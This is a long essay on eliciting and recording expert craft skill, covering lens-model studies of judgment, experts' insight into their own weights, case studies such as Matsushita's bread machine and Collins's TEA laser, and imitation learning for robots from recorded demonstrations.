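Suppose a potter predicts how badly each pot will crack in the kiln, and a researcher has recorded wall thickness, dampness and a few other cues. If Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.75, G = 0.9 and C = 0.2, the first term of the equation is 0.54 and the second is about 0.08, so the potter's accuracy is about 0.62.

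If the potter's own equation replaces her, it applies her weights the same way every time, so Rs becomes 1, the second part disappears, and the accuracy is G × Re = 0.72. Everything in the equation came from her, yet it predicts cracks better than she does, because it gains 0.18 from consistency and loses only the 0.08 that came from C. She would do better than her equation only if C were above 0.45.

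C can reveal tacit skill. If the potter taps each pot and hears something useful that the researcher did not record, C goes up. Someone could take the cue list from CTA interviews, measure those cues on a few hundred pots, and calculate C. A value clearly above zero would mean that the potter knows something the list doesn't capture. Unlike the counts of what surgeons leave out, this test doesn't require another expert who can say what is missing.

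It doesn't show what is missing, though, or whether she could state it. If asked, she might simply say "I tap them." C also rises when an expert uses the listed cues in a way a weighted sum can't represent, such as worrying about thick walls only when the clay is damp. C can also miss skill altogether, because if the dampness figures come from the potter's own touch, her skill at feeling dampness is already in the inputs.

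### Models that outperform the judge

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known demonstration that a model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a personality test profile of 11 scores. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then checked both the psychologists and the equations against those diagnoses.

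| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical psychologist's equation | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The equation did better than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

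Goldberg found a small but real gain in accuracy from replacing a psychologist with a statistical model of that psychologist's judgments. Averaging the psychologists' judgments helped more, and a formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses helped much more. Goldberg therefore recommends modelling the judge only where nobody has reliable records of outcomes, as in much craft work.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their equations' accuracy averaged 0.64. The equations' advantage depended on who was judging and where the cues came from.

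| Type of task | Number of tasks | Judges' accuracy (r) | C | Equation's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges were novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Judges were experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Researchers supplied the cue values | 211 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to work out the cue values | 40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The advantage almost disappears for experts. They seem to have known useful things that the equations left out, which nearly made up for their inconsistency. However, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero in the many laboratory experiments that did not report it. Most of these probably used novices, so the gap between 0.03 and 0.17 is probably due in part to that assumption. The experts were no more accurate than the novices, but their tasks were different and somewhat less predictable.

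The last two rows are more relevant to bodily skill. In most of these studies, researchers gave the judges the cue values, which removes the perceptual part of the job. A doctor who reads "capillary refill delayed" only has to decide what it means. When judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, C was higher and the equation's advantage was half as large. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that working out the cue values may be the key to doing well. If so, most of this literature has tested how people combine cues and provides little evidence about how they perceive them.

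Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error. The averages above are therefore approximate. In another meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) again found that models did better than judges, but the advantage was larger when the standard of accuracy was objective than when it was subjective. A model of a wine judge may therefore improve on the judge less than a model of someone predicting cracks would.

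### Whether experts know their own weights

Researchers often test whether people know how they judge by asking them to divide 100 points among the cues, then comparing the points with the weights fitted to their judgments. The match is usually poor, and people tend to overstate the minor cues and understate the major ones. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, which Newell and Shanks review, the correlation was 0.34. Each of the eight cues was the most important according to at least one broker.

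In 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people a set of policies, each a profile of cue weights, and asked them to pick out their own. People did far better than their stated weights would suggest, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". It seems people can sometimes recognise a policy they can't state accurately.

Some of these participants said they had remembered the points they gave. The study of family doctors made such recall less likely by waiting ten months and showing the policies as bar charts. Each doctor saw 12 charts of fitted weights and chose the three that seemed closest to their own policy. Their three choices included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The figure was 50 per cent when the charts showed stated weights.

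*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which reports this study, also offers a less flattering explanation, that the doctors may have known which cues they paid attention to without knowing which ones swayed them. In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. Their choices resembled what they said influenced them, but not what influenced them according to the equations. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, had already tested and rejected the idea that doctors know what sways them but can't state it. So a doctor who picks out the right chart may only be recognising the cues they usually check.

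Part of the mismatch comes from how researchers ask. An expert typically states the weights once, after hundreds of judgments, while the equation draws on every judgment. Correlated cues can also contribute. A doctor might use weight and blood pressure interchangeably because they usually go together in real patients. If the researcher invents patients whose weight and blood pressure don't match, the doctor may switch between the two cues and truthfully call both very important, but the equation will give each only a moderate weight.

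People describe their own judgment policies more accurately when they are asked better questions. Lagnado and colleagues asked novices after every case how much they had relied on each cue, and found that the ratings agreed well with the fitted weights. Asking didn't change how accurately people did the task. Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to get flight instructors to describe their policies, and for 12 of 19 instructors the descriptions predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. That is the strongest result for interviewing in this literature, although it comes from one small study. Reilly and Doherty, by contrast, found that the fitted weights predicted new judgments better than the stated ones almost every time. Newell and Shanks accept that the fitted weights seem to capture "something else" that people did not communicate, but they think some of the difference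 between stated and fitted weights comes from the method.

### Why a good fit need not describe the thinking

An equation can predict an expert's judgments well even if the expert reaches them by a different process. Researchers call such models "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce the judgments but not necessarily the process.

A weighted sum fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct answers follow a different kind of rule. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour, and the rule for the correct answers was not a weighted sum. After training, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, while a weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated 0.89 with them.

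Experts may compare a case with ones they remember, as the chick sexers seemed to do with rare types, or check one cue at a time and stop once a cue decides the case. An expert who says "it looked like that batch from March" may be describing the judgment accurately, but would be scored as having poor insight if the study only compared weights. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover the expert's policy, one statistical and one verbal. When the two disagree, either could be wrong.

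An equation fitted to an expert's judgments can fail when conditions change if it relies on different cues than the expert does. Suppose a potter judges dryness by touch, but the equation gives colour a large weight because pale clay was usually dry in the cases it was fitted to. A delivery of naturally pale clay won't affect her judgments much, but it will make the equation's predictions less accurate, and the original fit would not have revealed this weakness.

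### When a judgment is worth capturing

A model also copies an expert's mistakes. If all the experts in a trade believe something false about a cue, a model of their judgments will reproduce the error, and averaging their judgments won't remove it.

Klein has spent much of his career studying successful intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying how intuition fails. They expected to disagree when they wrote about it together, but they largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The situation can still be uncertain, as in poker, where luck plays a large part but better moves reliably improve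 a player's chances.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing about their performance, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

Reputation has a similar weakness. Researchers who study experts at work usually identify them by asking their colleagues, and Kahneman and Klein accept this method when the colleagues' consensus reflects real success. Fire crews, for example, can see whose fires spread. In a trade where nobody finds out who was right, colleagues may nominate whoever sounds most convincing.

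In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members had done in research on judgment and asked what the tasks had in common. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and soil judges were among those who did well. Clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers did badly, and doctors and nurses had mixed results. The successful groups tended to judge things rather than human behaviour, and to face similar problems repeatedly with feedback on the results.

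Goldberg's judges were clinical psychologists, and the 0.34 correlation came from stockbrokers. Some of the most famous evidence against expert judgment therefore comes from two professions that Shanteau lists as ones where it tends to be weak. A potter's work seems much more like grain inspection, because clay behaves regularly and a collapsing pot gives immediate feedback. But potters also judge whether a bowl is beautiful, and for that they get only other people's opinions, with no outcome to check against.

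### Experts who contradict themselves

Wine judging shows how inconsistent such opinions can be. In a study published in 2008, the winemaker Robert Hodgson slipped three glasses from the same bottle into each panel's set of 30 wines at a large American competition. Only about one judge in ten scored the repeated wine within a single medal class. Another one in ten sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold.

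A low Rs could mean that the expert is erratic, or that the expert reliably uses something the equation leaves out. Having the expert judge the same items twice helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose Rs is 0.75, so the equation accounts for 0.75², or 56 per cent, of the variation in the expert's ratings. If the two rounds of ratings correlate at 0.90, about 90 per cent of the variation is stable, so 34 percentage points are a consistent response to something the equation leaves out. If the two rounds correlate at only 0.56, the equation already accounts for all the stable variation.

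Unlike C, this gap can be calculated without outcomes, so it suits crafts that have none. The expert must not recognise the repeated items, which is easy to arrange with wine in numbered glasses but hard with a distinctive pot. The gap may also reflect a stable prejudice rather than a skill. Goldberg reports that for many common clinical judgments, an equation predicts the judge about as well as the judge's own consistency allows, which would make the gap small, but those judges mostly worked from numbers that somebody else had measured.

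An expert's labels reflect everything that shaped the judgments, including factors the expert could not have described in an interview and the expert's own inconsistency. Random errors in training data tend to cancel out over many cases, which is how Goldberg could fit useful equations to psychologists' inconsistent judgments. Consistent biases remain, however, and a large neural network can also memorise individual errors.

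Random errors do more damage in a test, because each label has to be right by itself. (Disagreement between experts limits test scores too.) Having the expert judge each item several times and averaging the results helps. If two rounds of ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k rounds is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

provided the errors are independent. With r = 0.6, three rounds give 0.82. Before paying for that, a builder can hide a few dozen repeats in the first batch and see how often the expert agrees with themselves.

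## Case studies of craft and bodily skill

A statistical model can show that a potter uses knowledge missing from the cue list, but it can't identify that knowledge. One way to identify it is to have someone learn the craft and note where they go wrong. The most famous attempt led to a home bread-making machine, and scholars have argued ever since about how much of a baker's skill went into it.

### The bread-making machine

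In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita was developing the Home Bakery, a fully automatic home bread machine, but an early prototype made disappointing bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, suggested training with the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel, which had a reputation for the best bread in the city. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). Tsoukas (2002) quotes their account at length in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* before arguing against it.

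Tanaka watched the baker and copied him, but failed repeatedly. Her bread came out quite different from his although they used the same ingredients, so she began to ask how their kneading differed. At this stage neither could explain the difference systematically. Her colleagues were puzzled too, and Matsushita sent engineers to the hotel to knead dough themselves.

Tanaka eventually gave the engineers the phrase "twisting stretch" as a rough image of the movement. They also adjusted the machine's propeller when she told them to make it turn faster or more strongly. To get the twisting stretch, they added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, they had a design that, according to Nonaka and Takeuchi, reproduced the baker's stretching technique and the quality of bread Tanaka had learned to make. The machine went on sale in 1987.

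Nonaka and Takeuchi call this "knowledge conversion". Tanaka acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working beside him, then made it explicit as "twisting stretch". The engineers combined it with their own knowledge and built it into the machine and its manual. If Nonaka and Takeuchi are right, a good apprentice can turn a craft skill into a specification, which is what someone writing a rubric for craft work wants to do.

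Tsoukas, relying on Polanyi's two kinds of awareness, thinks that nothing was converted. Once Tanaka turns her attention to the sensations in her hands, she is thinking about kneading, which is different from doing it. She can state a technique, but the rest of her skill appears only in the bread she makes. Tsoukas accepts that "twisting stretch" was useful, but compares it to a teacher's "look at this" or "compare this to that", which directs a learner's attention to something they had overlooked. That would explain why the engineers had to handle dough as well as hear the phrase. However, the argument is partly a matter of definition. If anything Tanaka can state counts as mere technique, no description of kneading could prove Tsoukas wrong.

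Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, made bread with and without a machine and compared what people had to do in each case. They found that the machine mimics only the mechanical counterpart of a few of the baker's actions. It works because other people, whom a master baker would not need, supply what is missing. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" because it fits into a world that people have rearranged around it. Somebody has to buy flour of a predictable kind, measure it, and decide whether the loaf is good enough to eat.

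Mondaca (2023), in *La máquina de hacer pan*, agrees that the machine lacks the baker's skill but finds this social explanation incomplete. In her view, long familiarity lets a baker perceive the surroundings in ways that guide what to do next, and the machine lacks this perception.

The evidence for the original story is also thin. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay points out that Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes describe the problem as the taste of the bread and sometimes as the kneading. He argues that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, so other changes made during development may have solved the problem. (This objection seems weaker than it looks, because kneading affects texture, and people may well call a dense loaf bad-tasting.) Nonaka and Takeuchi also mention extensive experimentation but don't report what it contributed. British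 bakeries were already kneading large batches of dough by machine in the 1940s. Gourlay concludes that the engineers designed a new way of making bread rather than imitating a baker.

The facts support Gourlay and Collins and Ribeiro on what is in the machine. Its ribs can stretch dough without any of the judgment a baker uses to tell when the dough has stretched enough. But Nonaka and Takeuchi are probably right that the apprenticeship helped, because it gave the team someone who knew what the dough should be like and could talk to engineers. When Tanaka told the engineers to make the propeller move faster, she was correcting a particular attempt, which she could do without explaining how she knew. Some of the baker's skill may therefore have shaped the machine through Tanaka's corrections, roughly as supervision shapes a neural network.

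Even that is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared loaves from machines with and without the ribs, or given the same problem to a team that never visited the hotel.

### The laser builders

Harry Collins's study of the gas laser has a clearer measure of success, because a laser either works or it doesn't. He studied the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories: a defence laboratory, another government laboratory and five university departments.

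Written sources alone were not enough for anyone Collins spoke to, so the laboratories that succeeded visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. Of the 12 main transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved people moving for a long period. Attempts often failed even after a visit, and the visitors had to return or telephone again. One group outside the seven built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

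Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* how a correct circuit diagram for a laser could mislead a builder. The diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode but not where to put it. Because the capacitor is big and heavy, anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would instead build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

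Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, a third had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that conversation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000. An expert's rubric might contain similar mistakes, such as a strict but untested tolerance that everyone in the trade believes in.

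Some of the missing knowledge was withheld rather than tacit, because the scientists were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors had to know what to ask before they could learn anything useful from these scientists.

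Yet secrecy can't explain everything, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A Canadian scientist noticed that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant.

Collins avoids claiming that nobody could ever build the laser from published sources. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the article's authors to check the tolerances. The study also can't separate the effects of the different things a visit provides. Visitors see the apparatus, ask questions, and learn that the laser can be built. Any of these might have been decisive, and good photographs might have replaced some of them.

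The quality factor of a crystal indicates how slowly it loses energy as it vibrates. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

### Recording makers at work

Other researchers have set out to record craft skill. *A tacit understanding* (Wood, Rust and Horne, 2009) describes a project to pass on the skills of master craftsmen who make traditional folding knives in Sheffield, England. Nicola Wood, a designer, worked with an "expert learner", who learned from a master and helped to uncover what the master knew. According to *Craft knowledge* (2011), a page on the project's blog, the designer recorded the work on video and summarised it in drawings and flow charts, which helped to put the knowledge into words.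 The designer and the expert learner then turned it into learning materials for novices.

The learner's own attempts at the work were therefore part of the method. *A Tacit Understanding* describes the resulting knowledge as implicit in the learning materials rather than stated in formal conclusions.

According to *Conclusion further research* (2011), another page on the blog, novices made very competent folding knives within a few weeks, some of them using only the online materials and the support of their online community. This is good evidence that people can learn a fair amount of manual skill without meeting a master. But the novices could ask each other questions and learn from each knife that didn't close properly. A model trained on the same materials would have neither advantage unless somebody provided it. A competent knife is also well below a master's standard, and without a comparison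 group it's hard to tell how much the expert learner helped the novices.

Batra, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to record the improvisation that ordinary instructions leave out. For *(De)composing Craft*, they interviewed 16 experienced makers, including a machinist, a baker and several knitters, and used the interviews to define seven patterns for describing a craft workflow. The examples below come from carving a wooden spoon.

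| Pattern | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity shift | How much detail a step needs | Detailed marks during the first carving |
| Reflective loop | Sensing the material and adjusting to it | Responding to changes in the grain |
| Note-to-self | Details that observation may miss | Pressure on the tool |
| External link | Help from outside sources | Scandinavian carving videos |
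| Segment | A distinct part of the job | Rough shaping, detail work or finishing |
| Branch | A departure from the usual method | Working around a knot |
| Revision loop | Trying something, undoing it and doing it again | Correcting an inaccurate mark |

To test the patterns, seven expert crocheters each filmed themselves working for 15 to 20 minutes while describing what they were doing. A language model turned each video into a workflow diagram, which the crocheter corrected and another expert then studied.

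Talking and reviewing the diagram brought out some knowledge that people had left out. One crocheter realised that she had never mentioned how many rows to make. Another learned from a colleague's explanation exactly where to insert the hook. Video recorded movements that are hard to describe, although a knitter complained that a finger often blocks the view. Neither the discussion and diagram review nor the video captured much about touch. The machinist said that an image or a video might not show how much force he had used to bend metal. A crocheter said of her technique, "I just like feel [it] in my body at this point", and had trouble putting it into words.

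The baker said that narrated filming makes a job take two to three times longer, partly because she has to wash the dough off her hands to check the camera.

Batra and colleagues call apprenticeship the "gold standard" for sharing craft knowledge, but their interviews offer mixed evidence. A sculptor decided he could not learn to knit from YouTube and went to a workshop, where someone occasionally came by to point out small mistakes. Another participant had learned to knit from YouTube and now manages a knitting studio.

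The test of the patterns was also fairly easy. The crocheters studied each other's diagrams for about ten minutes and discussed them, but nobody had to crochet from one. As experts, they could also fill in whatever the diagrams left out. Asking a novice to make the same object from a diagram would have been a much harder test.

### Why craft is hard to explain in an interview

The machinist described the force he used as "a decent amount". He may know precisely how hard to push, but he has no shared scale for telling someone else. A learner can't work out from a note such as "tool pressure" how much is right. A force sensor could supply the number if somebody knew which force to measure and when.

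The right amount also changes with the material. Batra and colleagues give the example of a baker who normally stretches and folds the dough but slaps and folds it when it is wetter. The baker had written this rule on the recipe, but feeling when dough is wet enough for the rule to apply is harder than stating it. A bread machine largely avoids this problem by having its user measure out standard ingredients, which is one of the ways people rearrange the world to suit the machine.

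Continuous adjustment causes a different problem for CDM interviews, which rely on picking out decision points. A fire has only a few, but a baker kneading dough may change pressure with every push, so there are either hundreds of decisions to ask about or none that stand out.

What counts as good work depends partly on other people. One of the makers interviewed by Batra and colleagues had a Scandinavian craft book that left out the techniques because its readers would already know them, and Japanese sewing patterns that came without sizes. Neither omission would trouble the intended readers. Matsushita took its standard for bread from one hotel in Osaka, and Tanaka might have learned a different one from a baker in Paris. Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective, and interviewing one expert will recover only that person's version of it.

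### Learning a craft in order to describe it

An apprentice can sometimes explain steps that a master can't. Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict this, because a beginner still has to attend to what the master does automatically. An apprentice also makes mistakes that reveal what the instructions left out. Tanaka had a particularly good comparison because she and the baker used the same ingredients and still got different bread.

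This advantage may not last. As Tsoukas notes, Polanyi believed that apprentices unconsciously pick up rules that even the master doesn't know. An apprentice could therefore acquire the skill and be no more able than the master to explain it. It would be sensible to keep notes from the first day and record each failure before learning makes it hard to remember. The apprentice's explanations still need checking, since even Tanaka may have been wrong about why her bread improved.

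These cases cannot show how often apprenticeship works. The Home Bakery became famous because it succeeded, and a company that sent a developer to a bakery for months and learned nothing would be unlikely to publicise it. A single case can show that something is possible, as the Sheffield knives do for learning online, and it can suggest a cause to test, such as the position of a capacitor. To find out whether an apprentice's notes are worth collecting, a builder could give one group of novices the notes and another an ordinary manual, let both groups practise the same amount, and have experienced makers judge the results without knowing who made what.

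## Recorded performances as training data

A neural network, like an apprentice, can learn by copying an expert who explains nothing. In this method, called imitation learning, engineers train a model on demonstrations to predict the expert's next action from sensor data. The method can fail if the sensors missed the cue the expert relied on, or if the model relies on something else that usually appears alongside that cue.

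### Fitting a model to an expert's actions

Suppose sensors record a potter's hands and the wobble of the clay 20 times a second while she centres it. Ten minutes of work give 12,000 pairs, each made up of an observation o and the action a that she took. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total error:

total error = Σ loss(π(o), a)

Here π(o) is the action the model predicts, and the loss grows as the prediction gets further from what the potter did. Engineers call π a policy. No pair contains the rule "press harder when the wobble grows", but if she always does this, a policy that predicts her actions well will do it too.

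Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Engineers can test such a model on recordings they kept out of training, but a model that does very well on this test can still fail when it controls a robot.

### How small errors grow

If a policy makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps, independently each time, the chance that it gets through T steps without one is

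(1 − ε)^T

With ε at 1 per cent, the chance of 100 clean steps is only 37 per cent.

What happens after a mistake matters even more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that a learner who makes a mistake may then face observations quite unlike the expert's, and so make more mistakes. A skilled potter seldom lets the clay get badly off centre, so recordings of her contain few examples of correcting it. The table compares an imaginary robot that corrects every mistake on the next step with one that gets everything wrong after its first mistake.

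| Error rate | Steps in the task | Chance of no mistakes | Average wrong steps if it recovers | Average wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 13% | 2 | 114 |

At the lower error rate, the robot that can't recover takes nearly four times as many wrong steps when the task is twice as long. Real robots fall somewhere between the two.

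Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger, gets the expert's help with the situations the learner actually reaches. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it run. They then collect examples of how to recover from its errors, add these to the data, retrain, and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on two video games. The expert was a person for the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

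The expert still doesn't have to explain anything, only show what they would do. This can be awkward in a craft, though, because a potter watching a video of clay that a robot has pulled off centre would normally want to touch it before deciding. Taking over by remote control lets her feel the clay only if the controls pass the forces back to her. She also has to be available for every round.

An easier option is to stage the failures in advance, although this covers only the failures that somebody thought of. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot on ordinary demonstrations and on a second set in which someone deliberately put the robot in trouble, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover. One part of their system controls the instruments. Another part watches and issues instructions in words, which can include corrections such as "move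 the left gripper closer to me" if something goes wrong.

### Learning the wrong cue

More recordings usually lower the error rate, but they may do nothing about causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the real cue. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. It will then grasp the cup successfully until somebody moves the bowl, and no number of extra recordings with both in their usual places would expose the mistake.

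In a well-known driving example, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a related error, in which a policy that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action. The potter's recordings would make this error likely. If she changes what her hands are doing in only 2 per cent of the readings, a policy that always repeats the previous action will be right 98 per cent of the time, but a robot that follows this policy and starts with its hands still will never touch the clay.

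*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) proposed training policies on different assumptions about which inputs matter, then trying them out to see which assumption holds. This general remedy worked in simplified settings. The copycat researchers already knew that the previous action was the misleading input, so they found a simpler remedy that worked in more realistic settings.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix. The one general fix, asking the expert during the run as DAgger does, is expensive. The paper also mentions researchers who deny that causal confusion is a separate problem and instead blame feedback that leads the policy into unfamiliar situations. This disagreement matters less because the expert's corrections are a reasonable response to either problem.

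Experts can often say what doesn't matter when asked. Someone making coffee knows that the bowl is irrelevant but would never think to mention it, which is a clear case of omitted knowledge. An interviewer could draw it out with a hypothetical question of the kind used in CDM interviews, such as "Would you have reached somewhere else if the bowl had been across the room?" The builder can check the answer by moving the bowl, filming the expert again and seeing whether the expert's movements change.

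### What a recording leaves out

Film shows what a worker's hands did but not how hard they pressed. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, who works for the data company Objectways in southern India, explained the problem in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Many Indian households use steel plates, which a robot could grip hard and even drop without damage. The same grip would shatter the ceramic plates many Americans use.

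| What ordinary film misses | Example | Where a builder might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How hard a worker grips a plate | Pressure sensors on the hand or the tool |
| Other kinds of touch | Whether a child's foot is cold or dough is sticky | Temperature or moisture sensors, or tests of the material |
| Gaze | Which part of the pot the potter checks | An eye tracker |
| Rejected options | A harness that a fire commander thought of and ruled out | An interview soon afterwards |
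| The reason for a pause | Whether a surgeon stopped to look, to think or to wait for a colleague | An interview while watching the recording |

If a surgeon stops for five seconds to think, the recording shows the stillness but not what the surgeon was working out. A policy trained on the recording lacks that information, and may also learn the wrong behavior by copying the stillness alone.

*Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of 1,286 hours of video and one of the most thorough efforts to record skilled activity. It shows 740 people doing things such as cooking, repairing bicycles, dancing, climbing and playing music. They wore glasses that recorded video, sound, head movement and gaze direction, while four or five other cameras filmed them. The standard equipment had no sensor for touch or force, so a recording of someone making dumplings shows the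 dough folding but not how firmly the person pinched it.

Gaze is useful because it suggests which part of the scene the expert was using. *GABRIL* (2025) adds human gaze to training to make a policy less likely to rely on irrelevant objects. Adding gaze also improved the results of OREO, an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training to keep the policy from depending too heavily on any of them. But people sometimes look at things without using them, or use things they aren't looking straight at. Eye tracking would have revealed little about what the radiologists who sensed cancer in half a second were using, because the signal was apparently faint and spread through the breast.

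Adding a channel can also make a policy worse. The driving policy learned its bad habit from the speed reading, even though speed seems like information a driver needs. Builders should therefore train the same model with and without the new channel and compare how well the robot does the job, rather than how well the model predicts the recordings. Kim and colleagues tested their surgical system this way by removing the wrist cameras and, separately, the corrective instructions.

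### Expert commentary on film

Grauman and colleagues also hired 52 experts with coaching or teaching experience to comment on the Ego-Exo4D videos. The experts watched each video in full, then watched it again, pausing to comment, typically seven times per minute of video. They could draw on the picture, and they scored each performance from 1 to 10. They produced 117,812 comments in more than 6,000 hours, or about one for every three minutes of work.

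The researchers asked experts for criticism and advice instead of a description of what was happening. One expert said that a dancer's hands "should be a bit higher" and explained where the line of the arms should be. Such a remark is much easier to interpret than the same words in an interview, because the recording shows the moment it refers to. The chick sexer Heimer Carlson did something similar when he circled the important part of a photograph.

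The commentators were not the people in the videos, so they could only judge what they could see and hear. A cookery teacher can see on film that someone is folding dumplings clumsily but can't feel that the dough is too dry. The researchers also chose experts partly for how well they did in a live commentating exercise. This makes sense if the goal is to produce commentary, but it favours talkative experts, a problem Klein and MacGregor had warned about decades earlier. For about a tenth of the recordings, performers explained their own actions. They did this in separate takes because the researchers expected talking to slow them down. This also meant that if narrating a skill harmed the performance, the other recordings weren't affected.

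Grauman and colleagues offer the commentary as a general resource, so its value for training needs to be tested separately. A developer could train one model on the videos alone, a second on the videos with their comments, and a third on the videos with the comments shuffled among videos of the same activity. If the third model did as well as the second, any benefit over the first would come from general coaching advice, which is available much more cheaply in books.

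### What current robots can do

Developers want millions of hours of first-person video, and India has become an important source. NPR visited a textile factory in Karur where workers wear head cameras. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons there, had been told to wear one three times and learned only from the reporter that the video would train robots. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls the practice exploitation of labour. Leaving workers uninformed also means losing some of what they know, because a packer needs to know what the video is for before anyone can sensibly ask her what she checks for.

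Packing aprons takes practice but probably little fine perceptual judgment. Some of Objectways' Indian clients want help with robots that can tap rubber trees, a task that requires much more. The tapper has to cut deep enough to release the latex without wounding the tree, and a head camera doesn't record the bark's resistance.

Objectways also has staff film themselves doing jobs with hand-held claws like a robot's. One man screws lids on and off dozens of kinds of bottle, and the company repeats the process about 100 times. Using the claws avoids having to translate human finger movements into a robot's, but the man feels the lid only through the claw. That may be an advantage, since he can't rely on a sense of touch that the robot lacks.

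In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable so far. Humanoid robots using the model reportedly sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96 per cent success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). If the 96 per cent refers to single brackets and the robot doesn't correct its misses, it would sort a set of ten without a miss only 66 per cent of the time.

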